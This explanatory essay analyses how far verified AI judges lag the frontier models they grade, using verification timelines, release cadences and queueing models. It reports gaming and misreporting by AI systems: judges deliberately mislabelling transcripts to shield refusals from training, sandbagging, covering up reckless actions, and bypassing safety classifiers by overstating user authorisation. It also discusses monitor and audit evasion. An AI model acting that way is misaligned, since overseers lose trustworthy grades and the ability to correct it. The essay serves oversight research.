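# How far trusted AI judges may fall behind the frontier models they evaluate

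## What a trusted judge is and why it is older than the model it grades

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs. The graded model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the system being trained. The frontier policy is the most capable one at the time. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and judges now do much of the grading in both the training and testing of new models.

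Some developers and researchers want to restrict this work to judges that have been verified as trustworthy. Verification takes time, and new models come out in the meantime, so the newest verified judge is usually older and weaker than the model it has to grade. How far behind it falls depends on several quantities that are easy to treat as one but don't always move in the same direction.

### What judges do

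*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes two ways a judge can work. In direct assessment, the judge reads one response and gives it an absolute score. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one. Repeated comparisons give a ranking.

One use of a judge's results is to evaluate models. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models alongside its own Claude models, a Claude-based judge scored how each model behaved across a large set of interactions, and Anthropic published the averages. If the judge makes errors in this kind of test, the resulting chart is misleading.

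A judge's mistakes matter more in training, because the model being trained learns to do more of whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI's graders are language models that read transcripts and produce scores, which inform the reward. (CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers; RL is reinforcement learning.) *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training with a pairwise judge. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, the judge compares them, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the rest of the group. This took roughly six times longer than training with a judge that scores answers one at a time.

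### Honest errors and deliberate ones

All judges make mistakes, but we can correct a batch's average score for ordinary mistakes if we know two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80% accepts 55% of a batch. If a share *p* of the batch is correct, the judge should accept 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) of it. Setting that equal to 0.55 gives *p* = 0.5, so half the answers were right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses such error rates in a more elaborate estimate, which can also account for a judge that is better on some kinds of output than on others. The correction can't identify which answers the judge got wrong, so it helps less when each grade is a reward.

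It also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in use as they were in testing. A judge that misgrades on purpose breaks that assumption, and there is now some experimental evidence that this happens. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked judges to label whether a Claude model had complied with its operator's instruction in 18 transcripts. The model had refused on ethical grounds in all of them, so the right label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied a sentence in the prompt about how developers would use the label. When the prompt said that non-compliant transcripts would become negative training examples, discouraging such refusals in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 returned the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt said that compliant transcripts would become the negative examples, its error rate on the same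 transcripts was 3.3%. Calibrating this judge under the second prompt would therefore have greatly underestimated its error rate under the first.

These were constructed scenarios, and Lynch and colleagues had picked subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important: experiments meant to distress AI systems, and mass surveillance. Models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave wrong labels in between 1% and 15% of calls. These rates don't show that those models are reliable judges, because nobody had searched as hard for subjects that would affect their labels. A clearer, stricter rubric cut the error rate of another Claude model, Mythos Preview, from 85.6% to 6.7%, although about three quarters of its calls then returned no usable label, mostly because it declined to give one. When the researchers kept the original rubric and added an explicit option to decline, Claude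 Sonnet 4.6 still returned the wrong label in 26.7% of calls. Many people would sympathise with the refusals that these judges were protecting, but the labels were still inaccurate.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found a less deliberate kind of shift. It gave three judge models the same 1,520 responses but varied what they were told would happen to the graded model. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, marked 33.1% of the borderline-harmful responses to one benchmark as unsafe when told nothing about consequences, and 23.3% when told that high scores would get the graded model deployed to millions of users. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments. Gupta and colleagues suspect a trained habit of avoiding conflict. The shift isn't good evidence of scheming, because a judge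 reasoning about consequences should have become stricter at the prospect of wide deployment. The search result does suggest that reading a judge's reasoning is a poor way to catch this kind of bias.

The harder case is a judge that grades accurately in every test and misgrades only when the grade matters. No number of accuracy tests can rule this out.

### What "trusted" means

In this debate, "trusted" usually has the meaning given by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He calls a model trusted when its overseers are sure it isn't egregiously unaligned, by which he means trying to defeat their safety measures in order to grab power. This definition is narrow, so a trusted judge can still be careless, too fond of long answers, or wrong. It can probably also have the kind of leniency that Gupta and colleagues measured, since that doesn't seem to require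 any plan.

Whether a model is trusted depends partly on what its overseers know. An aligned model is still untrusted if it is capable enough that it could be scheming and nobody can show that it isn't. If overseers trust a model that is trying to defeat them, they have made a mistake in verifying it.

Overseers can also trust a model because it is too weak to think through a long deception, whatever it would do if it were smarter. They can test what a model is able to do more easily than they can establish its motives. But this reason for trust no longer applies once models pass a certain capability ceiling, and above it overseers need positive evidence about the model itself. Ryan Greenblatt, in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety*, thinks it plausible that the best trusted models will stay close to the level at which he was writing, though he expects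 them to get a lot more capable.

### Three releases

Suppose a developer releases models A, B and C six months apart, and verifying each one takes eight months from its release. The models score 100, 110 and 125 on some capability scale. All these numbers are invented.

| Month | Event | Frontier policy | Newest trusted judge | Lag (months) | Lag (generations) | Capability gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
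| 0 | A comes out | A | none | – | – | – |
| 6 | B comes out | B | none | – | – | – |
| 8 | A passes | B | A | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| 12 | C comes out | C | A | 12 | 2 | 25 |
| 14 | B passes | C | B | 6 | 1 | 15 |

The developer has no trusted judge for the first eight months, unless it kept one from before A. When A passes at month 8, B has already been out for two months, so A is grading a stronger model from the start. The lag doubles when C arrives at month 12, although the judge has not changed. C will pass at month 20, and the judge will catch up with the frontier only if no fourth model has appeared by then.

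The eight months are the verification time, V, and the six months are the release interval, R. The lag, L, is the time between the releases of the newest trusted judge and the frontier policy, so it jumps when a stronger model comes out and drops when an older one passes verification. The generation lag is the number of frontier releases in that time. The capability gap is the difference between the two models' scores.

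In the table, the lag is the same at months 8 and 14, whether measured in months or generations. The gap is 50% larger at month 14 because C was a bigger step than B.

Real releases show the same thing more starkly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 stands at 150. Imagine that GPT-4, from March 2023, had been the newest trusted judge when Claude 3 Opus took the record in February 2024. Subtraction in Epoch's table gives a lag of eleven and a half months, one generation and 0.3 points, a gap well within the margin of error. Now let GPT-5, from August 2025, be the judge and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, the policy. The lag in months is a little shorter, at ten, but it spans seven record-setting releases and 12.5 points. (Those seven came from three companies, so a developer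 that can verify only its own models would count fewer.)

Generations are an especially unreliable unit for measuring a judge's lag, because the pace of releases has changed so much. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year. Since it lost the lead in February 2024, the top spot has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A judge one year behind would have been about one generation behind in GPT-4's day, but would be about seven behind at seven weeks per leader.

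A lag in months is also only a rough guide to a gap in capability. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anybody can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 points. But Epoch also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate four months would be worth fewer than 5 points. Epoch likens the 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The frontier moves in uneven steps, and an average over dates needn't match an average over scores. Nobody chose these open-weight models for their trustworthiness, so their lag isn't evidence of how long verification takes.

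A recent release date can also make a judge seem more capable than it is. GPT-5.5 Instant came out in May 2026 and scores about 6 points below GPT-5, which is nine months older. A developer might well verify a small new model like that quickly, and its judge would then seem nearly current going by release date alone. Here, "newest trusted judge" therefore means the newest trusted model that was at the frontier when it came out.

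### What the gap costs

A developer that insists on a trusted judge may give up some grading accuracy. The amount it gives up is the accuracy the best available judge would have if it graded honestly, minus the accuracy of the newest trusted judge, with both measured on the frontier policy's outputs. This difference can't be negative, because the trusted judge is one of the available judges.

The accuracy lost by using a trusted judge is measured against how well the best available judge would do if it graded honestly. That judge is typically a frontier model that nobody has verified. Its score on questions with known answers estimates how well it could grade, but is much weaker evidence of how it would grade when the result affects something it has been trained to protect. In practice, an untrusted judge might do worse than the trusted one even where the estimated loss is large.

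The gap in accuracy between the best available judge and the trusted judge can shrink even as the trusted judge gets worse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the best judge grades about 90% of the policy's answers correctly today and the trusted judge about 80%, a gap of 10 percentage points. A year later, the policy's work is much harder to check, and the best judge is right 75% of the time and the trusted judge 70%. The gap has halved to 5 points. If both judges were guessing between two options, the gap would be zero and neither would be useful. A small gap shows only that the requirement for trust isn't what is limiting the grading. If the trusted judge is also inaccurate, faster verification won't help much.

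An accurate judge may still not be a useful one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures accuracy and usefulness separately for judges that supply training reward. In one of its examples, a judge scores eight responses to the same query, giving rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 are tied and give the policy no signal about which response was better. If all eight had received 0.8, every grade might have been defensible, but the policy would have learned nothing from the group, because this kind of training relies on differences in reward between responses in the same group.

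Predicting how far a trusted judge may fall behind therefore means answering several questions, each of which depends on the one before. The first two are how long verification takes and how large a lag results, given the pace of releases. The next are how much capability the frontier gains during that lag, how much the gap reduces grading accuracy, and whether the remaining accuracy is enough for the job. Nobody seems to have published a forecast that covers all of these. For the invented developer with models A, B and C, verification takes eight months, the lag is six or twelve months, and the gap is between 10 and 25 points. Experiments with real judges are needed to find the grading accuracy and whether it is enough, because neither can be worked out from the table.

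## How long it takes to verify that a model can be trusted

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of V, the time from a model's release to the decision that it can serve as a trusted judge. Developers describe their tests at length but rarely say how long the testing takes. The few durations they give range from a day to several weeks, and none covers the whole process.

The time needed to verify a model depends mainly on what overseers accept as grounds for trust. They might accept tests showing that the model is too weak to scheme, audits of its behaviour and internals, or a record of good conduct in use. They might also require less evidence and trust the model only to grade.

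### Models that are too weak to scheme

To trust a model because it is weak, overseers have to show that it couldn't pursue a hidden goal for long without revealing it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, covers three abilities a model would need to scheme successfully: reasoning about a complicated plan without writing it down, keeping a secret, and choosing the right moment to act.

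In one of the tests, SHADE-Arena, the model gets an ordinary task along with a secret harmful one, and the testers count how often it finishes the secret task without a monitor noticing. Earlier Claude models almost never succeeded when they wrote out long chains of reasoning, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. In another test, an investigator model spends a long conversation trying to extract a password, and no recent Claude model could reliably keep it secret.

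Tests like these run automatically, so a developer can probably finish them in days. Checking the results by hand takes longer, and developers can't safely skip it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. A model that cheats looks more capable than it is. Here, overestimating capability would tend to delay trust, but somebody still has to read the transcripts to find the cheating.

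Underestimating a model's capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. A model might do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and overseers would then trust a model that is stronger than it looks. Greenblatt, in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety*, suggests looking for suspicious trends, such as an ability that stops improving as models get bigger. This only works if overseers trust the weaker models' scores, so verifying a new model depends partly on having older models that are already trusted.

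Anthropic made a similar comparison across its own releases. Mythos Preview fit the trend on the secret tasks but did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at keeping the password and at taking an action at a chosen low frequency. Anthropic called this surprising. After reading transcripts, it attributed the weaker result on the frequency task to the model's habit of second-guessing itself. It thought sandbagging was unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

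### The capability ceiling

Every gain in secret-keeping or hidden reasoning makes the argument from weakness slightly less convincing, until a model reaches the capability ceiling. Above that ceiling, more testing of the same kind doesn't help, because the tests would correctly show that the model could scheme. If trust rests on this argument alone, V is infinite for such a model.

The ceiling is a level of capability, so it does not depend on the date. If overseers accept weakness as the only reason to trust a model, their newest trusted judge will be the last frontier model below the ceiling, however many models come out afterwards.

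In practice, the ceiling on how capable a trusted model can be is blurry. Anthropic thinks that models up to Opus 4.6 couldn't reliably hide coherent bad goals across heavy use, but it claims only moderate confidence that Mythos Preview couldn't get through an alignment assessment undetected. A cautious overseer might trust nothing more capable than Opus 4.6, while a more relaxed one might accept Mythos Preview, even if they agreed on every test score. Better monitoring also raises the ceiling, because "too weak to scheme" means too weak to get past a particular set of overseers.

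In May 2025, Greenblatt forecast that the best trusted models would probably improve a lot, but might not. He found a lack of progress especially plausible if very powerful AI arrives soon. He doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that methods for finding positive evidence about a model's motives need years of work. If capabilities advance faster than those methods, weakness remains the only basis for trusting a model, and the limit on how capable a trusted model can be stays roughly where it was.

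Anthropic's position on Opus 4.6 gives some support to his main prediction. The model came out in February 2026, nine months after he wrote, and Anthropic still considered it too weak to hide a coherent plan. But this is a developer's judgement of its own model. Because it relies on the model's weakness and past conduct, it gives little evidence about whether overseers can trust a model that clearly *could* scheme.

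### Audits of behaviour and internals

Above the ceiling, overseers need evidence about what the model is inclined to do. Anthropic gets much of it from an automated audit, summarized in *Automated Behavioral Audit*. An investigator model puts the new model through about 2,300 simulated sessions built from roughly 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigator can write the new model's instructions, play the user, fake its tool results, and rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scores the new model's behaviour on about 30 dimensions.

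Verifying that a model can be trusted as a judge therefore already requires another model to act as a judge. Anthropic considered whether its graders might be hiding problems in the models they grade. In key settings, its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand, including a substantial minority chosen at random or by other methods that didn't rely on the grader's scores. They found few important misses and no signs of deliberate tampering. This reading is probably the slowest part of the audit, because the sessions can run in parallel and the scenarios can be reused.

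The shortest published duration is the 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced, which a model must pass before wider use as an agent inside the company. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the review. An early version of Mythos Preview passed an alignment review and went into internal use on February 24, 2026. Staff then saw early versions take reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, apparently try to cover them up. Anthropic later admitted that it hadn't known how much risk the model posed when it first deployed it internally. A short review can stop a model with glaring problems, but it didn't find the behavior that staff saw after deployment.

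Anthropic published its risk report on April 7, six weeks after that first internal use. During that time it observed the model in use, changed the model's training and assessed it again. Six weeks is probably the best available figure for how long a full pre-release assessment takes at a large developer. But Anthropic was judging whether the risk from the model was acceptable, not whether the model should grade its successors, so the figure doesn't measure V.

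Longer audits can also miss problems. Anthropic tests its audit by training models to misbehave and checking whether the audit finds them. Its audits caught the misaligned models in earlier exercises, though in one exercise the automated version caught only seven of ten quirky models. The audit missed the most recent planted model, which wrote flawed code only after several sessions that shared the same memory file. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, and nothing in the company's normal use of its models would have triggered it. But a new tool could change how the models are used, so an audit result only holds for the kinds of use the auditors considered.

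The earlier exercises also used models well behind the frontier, such as variants of Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Success in those exercises is therefore weaker evidence of how well the audit would work on a misaligned model as capable as Mythos Preview.

A model may also realise it's being tested and behave better than usual. To check for this, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Mythos Preview produces when it recognises a test. The model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that behaves well only when it thinks it's being tested.

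The audit's main protection against a model recognising that it's being tested is data from real use inside the company. The audit takes longer than it seems to, because part of its credibility comes from watching the model work, and nobody can do that in a day.

### Why verification may get slower

AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) examines how well methods like these will continue to work, drawing on the literature and on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and concludes that oversight probably will get worse unless developers act to prevent it. Current methods work partly because today's models happen to reason in readable text, have a limited ability to game tests, and represent things internally in ways that people can interpret. Future models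 may not have those properties.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the study, reports that frontier models are getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. The experts disagreed about honeypots, scenarios built to tempt a model into misconduct. AISI notes that this dispute affects how much weight alignment tests can carry in deciding whether to release a model.

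People can disagree about what either result of a honeypot test shows. A model that behaves well may have spotted the trap, and one that behaves badly may have been playing along with a story that no real user would produce.

The study gives several reasons to expect V to grow, though it doesn't estimate V. As models get better at recognising fake scenarios, testers will need more realistic ones, which take longer to build. If tests lose credibility anyway, overseers will have to rely more on observing models in real use, which is slower. The decision may also be delayed long after a test has finished if experts can't agree on what the result means.

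Weaker oversight would also lower the capability ceiling. If a new model reasons mostly in its internal state and writes little down, it could hide a plan that an equally capable model today would have to write out. Overseers could then treat weakness as a reason to trust a model only at lower levels of capability than before.

Verification can also go out of date. Taylor and colleagues want developers to forecast whether the properties they rely on will last, so that safety arguments don't "silently expire". Even if a judge's weights stay the same, its instructions, its tools and the models it grades may change. Overseers may have to repeat some of the verification after each change, and V doesn't include that work because it measures only the time to a first decision.

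All of this is a forecast, based on expert judgement about the period before AI fully automates AI research. AISI says existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. In an informal note on the study, Taylor describes current oversight as "Not great, not terrible". He thinks overseers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, but find it much harder when the model is unaware of the problem, for example when it has a hidden trigger. New methods might make verification faster, but Taylor and colleagues think the current candidates are too immature to make up for what may be lost.

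### A record of good conduct

Overseers could use a model for a while and see what it does. Anthropic relies on this for its older models. It argues that if any of them had been consistently pursuing bad goals, staff or customers would have noticed warning signs by now, because those models weren't good enough at hiding things. The argument depends on the models being bad at hiding things as well as on their clean record, because a model that could hide its goals for months might have a clean record too.

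Suppose a model gets *n* good opportunities to do harm and takes each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it acts exactly once is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, and for large *n* that chance is only about 37%. Anthropic finds this somewhat reassuring, because a model trying to get away with a single attack would more likely than not either never attack or attack at least twice. But at the same *p* there's also about a 37% chance that the model never attacks, which would leave a misaligned model with a clean record. At that *p*, overseers would have to watch about 3*n* opportunities for a 95% chance of at least one attempt.

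How long verification takes depends on how often the model has an opportunity to misbehave. If it gets one opportunity a week and acts on one in ten, overseers need 29 weeks for a 95% chance of catching it, assuming they notice every attempt. If they notice half, they need 59 weeks. A model with thousands of users might get dozens of opportunities a day, in which case a few days would be enough. But the opportunities that matter most are probably rare, and a judge that misgrades only when the stakes are very high may not encounter such a case for months.

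Overseers also find out about misconduct late. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had accessed an Australian government portal in June. Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure of incidents during its evaluations covered evaluations going back to April. Anthropic may have known about some of the incidents earlier, so the gap of about three months could overstate how long discovery took. Still, misconduct from the past month or two may not have been discovered yet. An overseer who wants three months without known misconduct, and allows another two for late discoveries, can't trust a model until five months after it goes into use.

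Late discoveries can also weaken the evidence for trusting a model. A technical error gave Anthropic's reward code access to Mythos Preview's written reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and overseers then learn less from reading it. The error also affected Opus 4.6's training. When Anthropic reported it in April, Opus 4.6 had been out for about two months and was already monitoring Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

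After a model is changed, the work of verifying that it can be trusted has to be partly repeated. All of the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions, before Anthropic made some of its most effective changes to the model's training. Those changes presumably improved the model, but months of experience with an earlier version are only indirect evidence about its replacement.

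Anthropic argues that similar training processes tend to produce models that behave similarly, so some of the trust in an old model carries over to a new one. This could make verifying the new model much faster. But Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before for Mythos Preview, because it was a bigger improvement on Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been on their predecessors (Anthropic described a "striking leap" in its benchmark scores). The models that improve most may therefore take the longest to verify.

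Audit results don't improve steadily from one release to the next. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model yet on the automated behavioural audit. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 overall, though better than Mythos 5. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use had also caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An overseer who approved Mythos 5.1 because Opus 5 did well would have approved a slightly worse model.

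### Trusting a model only to grade

A developer could gather evidence only that a model grades honestly, without claiming to know how it would behave in other tasks. The developer would give the model outputs known to be bad, including some that a misaligned judge might deliberately approve, and check whether it reports them.

Anthropic ran a few small tests of this kind, using scenarios in which a misaligned monitor might overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It saw nothing worrying, but concedes that the scenarios, which a model had written, probably weren't very realistic. It relied mostly on Opus 4.6 to grade the results. These tests, and the tens of hours that Anthropic's researchers spent checking other graders' work by hand, suggest that a basic check of a judge takes weeks at most.

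Tests show whether a judge can be trusted only for the kinds of grading they cover. In experiments by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy depended on how developers would use its labels. A developer who had tested only the prompt that produced few errors would have approved the judge without seeing the errors it made under other prompts. To avoid this, developers have to vary the consequences of the grades as well as the material being graded, which takes more time.

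### What developers do now

Developers already use models to monitor other models without waiting for formal verification. At Anthropic, Opus 4.6 monitored most internal use of Mythos Preview, one frontier model ahead of it, and human researchers reviewed about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. Opus 4.6 was in use as a monitor by early April, at most about two months after its release, so V would be about two months or less if using a model as a monitor counts as a decision to trust it.

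It probably shouldn't count, because Opus 4.6 was also the previous frontier model, and a developer might choose it for its price, speed or familiarity. Anthropic doesn't always use an older model to check a newer one. The alignment section of one of its system cards includes Claude's own review of the assessment, alongside reports from pilot use, monitoring of internal use and a review of training data. For Claude Opus 4.7, the reviewer was Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had decided not to release generally.

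OpenAI monitors its coding agents with its most powerful models. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI described the system. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that the system covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic and reviews it about 30 minutes later. Using the most powerful models keeps the capability gap between monitor and agents near zero, but it gives up the protection that an older, weaker monitor might offer, because if the newest model were scheming, its monitor might be too.

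No developer seems to publish which models it trusts as judges or when it decided to trust each one. Without those dates, outsiders can't calculate V. At least one researcher who has worked on AI control expects that companies won't verify every release, because setting a few traps for a monitor takes much less work than proving that it can be trusted.

Outsiders would also struggle to check a list if one existed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each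 finding and withdraw it automatically when those assumptions stop holding.

Outside testers sometimes get access to a model before its release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, to see whether they would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, which is useful evidence but falls well short of showing that a model would never do it.

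### Adjusting an old judge to a new model

Even a fully trusted judge may not be ready when a new model arrives. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a typical AI company that uses coding agents. One hazard it describes is "model swap discontinuity", in which the company upgrades its agent and the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitor's alert thresholds and rules still suit the old agent. The mismatch lasts until somebody updates the monitor.

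The correction for a judge's errors described earlier can go wrong in the same way. Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest judge accepts 90% of the old model's correct answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. The new model's mistakes are harder to spot, so the same judge, unchanged and still honest, rejects only 60% of them. If half of the new model's answers are correct, the judge accepts 65% of them all. A developer who still used the old error rates would conclude that about 64% of the answers were correct.

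Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company and haven't confirmed that the problem occurs at any real one. They also assume in their methods that nobody is trying to defeat the monitoring. But their proposed rule seems sensible either way: when a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, the company should either upgrade them or restrict the model to what they cover.

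Verifying that a model can be trusted adds a second delay, which starts again with every new frontier model. This delay may be fairly short. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring system that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview and found new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Even so, if new models arrived every seven weeks, three weeks of testing for each would take up a large share of the time between releases.

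### A rough range for V

The table combines published durations with some guesses, so the totals are illustrations, not estimates for any real developer. It allows a week to set traps for a judge and two weeks to read its work. The six weeks come from Mythos Preview, and the five months for a clean record come from the calculation above. V starts at release, so the last column assumes that the developer has already done up to six weeks of the work by then.

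| What overseers accept | Total time | V, with six weeks done before release |
|---|---|---|
| Honest grading in tests | 3 weeks | 0 |
| An audit with pilot use | 6 weeks | 0 |
| An audit, then a clean record in wide use | about 6½ months | 5 months |
| Weakness alone, for a model above the ceiling | never | never |

A developer with enough staff could shorten the work in the first two rows, or finish it before release as the table assumes. It can't do much about the third row, because the three months of wide use can't begin until the model is released, and extra staff wouldn't shorten them.

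## When the lag stays constant and when it grows

It's easy to conclude that a trusted judge must fall further and further behind the frontier. The argument goes like this:

1. Only verified models may judge.
2. Verifying a model takes V months.
3. A new frontier model comes out every R months.
4. V is longer than R.
5. So the newest trusted judge falls ever further behind.

The first four statements can all be true while the fifth is false. Suppose a university admits a new class every year and takes four years to graduate each one. Its newest graduates started four years before its newest students, and that gap never grows, because several classes study at the same time. Similarly, the first four statements imply that the newest judge is always at least one generation old, but not that its lag increases.

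Network engineers have studied almost the same problem. A sensor sends readings over a slow network, and the goal is to keep the receiver's latest reading as recent as possible. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines the age of the receiver's information as the time since the sensor took the newest reading that has arrived. If we replace readings with models and the network with verification, the age is the time since the newest trusted judge was released.

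The judge's age rises by one month per month until a newer model becomes trusted and replaces it. The age then drops to the time the newer model took to get from release to trust. Just before the drop, the age equals the time the old judge took to become trusted plus the time since then. So the age can keep growing only if models take longer and longer to become trusted, or if new models become trusted less and less often or not at all. The simple argument needs a further premise that implies one of these conditions.

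The lag, L, is slightly smaller than the judge's age because it is measured only up to the frontier model's release. The difference is the time since that release, which is always less than R.

The five cases below are simple models with invented numbers, not forecasts. The arithmetic is original except where a source is named. Most of the cases use R = 3 months and V = 6 months. Three months is a little slow by current standards. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026), and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks later, based on the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Across all companies, the median leader on Epoch AI's index has kept the top spot for about seven weeks.

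### Case 1: verification in parallel

Suppose the developer starts checking every model on its release day and has enough staff to run two checks at once. The month-0 model passes at month 6, when the month-6 model comes out, and the month-3 model passes at month 9, when the month-9 model comes out. The lag stays at six months, or two generations, as long as V and R don't change.

If V isn't a multiple of R, the lag rises and falls around a constant average. For the developer with models A, B and C (V = 8 and R = 6), the lag would in the long run be six months two thirds of the time and twelve months the rest, which averages eight months, exactly V.

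This matches a result in *Can Determinacy Minimize Age of Information?* (Talak, Karaman and Modiano, 2018). If updates arrive every R months, each takes V months to process and none has to wait, the age peaks at R + V and averages R/2 + V. With R = 3 and V = 6, the judge's age climbs from six months to nine and averages 7.5. The frontier model is 1.5 months old on average, so the judge lags it by an average of six months.

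To keep the lag constant, the developer needs about V/R checks running at once. That is two in this example, but nearly four if a new model arrives every seven weeks. One team could handle them all, because much of V can consist of waiting. If an audit takes the team six weeks and the overseers then watch the model in use for several months, the team can finish each audit before the next model arrives and watch several models at the same time. The lag would still be long, but it would not grow.

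Unpredictable verification times can reduce the average lag. If each check takes either three months or nine, with equal probability, the average check still takes six months. But the average lag falls to 5.25 months, because a newer model sometimes passes quickly and makes an older model's slow check irrelevant. Talak and colleagues prove that when every item gets its own server, a fixed processing time gives the highest average age of any distribution with the same mean.

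The proof assumes that the time an item takes to process doesn't depend on the item, which may not be true of AI models. If the models that improve most take longest to verify, the models verified quickly will mostly be small improvements, and shortening the lag in months will add less to the judges' capability than it seems to.

### Case 2: one team that always takes the newest model next

Now suppose the developer has a single team, which can check only one model at a time. A model may then wait after release before its check starts. The definition of V counts from release, but in this case and the next, V means the time a check takes once it has started.

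The team finishes checking the month-0 model at month 6. It then skips the month-3 model and checks the month-6 model, finishing at month 12. The lag is six months at month 6, rises to nine at month 9 and drops back to six at month 12. The judge is therefore always two or three generations behind, and half of the releases never become judges.

The judge's age cycles between V and 2V (six and twelve months here) and averages 1.5V. Yates and colleagues get the same average for a sensor that sends a fresh reading whenever the network is free. The lag peaks at 2V − R, which is close to 2V when releases are frequent. If V isn't a multiple of R, the newest model may already be several weeks old when the team starts on it, and its age at that point adds less than R to these figures.

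With one team, the average lag is 7.5 months, compared with six when checks run in parallel. A developer with half the staff therefore has a judge that is only six weeks older on average, which seems a modest drawback. But unpredictable check times increase a single team's lag, because nothing else can pass while the team is stuck on a slow check. If checks take either three or nine months, its average lag rises to 8.25 months.

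The team also has to finish each check it starts. If it drops the current check whenever a newer model comes out, and models arrive every three months, it never completes a six-month check, and the old judge gets a month older every month. Irregular releases would let some checks finish. By a formula that Yates and colleagues report for random arrivals, only about 14% would finish at these average rates, and the judge's average age would be 22 months. They say such a system "thrashes". A safety team that drops its current check for each new flagship could end up in this position without anyone intending it.

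### Case 3: one team that verifies every model in order

If the team instead has to check every model, it checks the month-0 model until month 6, the month-3 model until month 12, the month-6 model until month 18, and so on. The table compares its lag, in months, with the lag in the previous two cases.

| Month | Parallel checks | One team, newest first | One team, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
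| 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 15 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 18 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 21 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 24 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The team that works in order is two generations behind at month 6, three at month 12 and five at month 24. When it finishes a check at month *t*, the lag is R + *t*(1 − R/V). With these numbers, the lag grows by half a month per month and reaches 33 months after five years. It grows because each model waits three months longer than the one before it for its check to start, although the check itself still takes six months.

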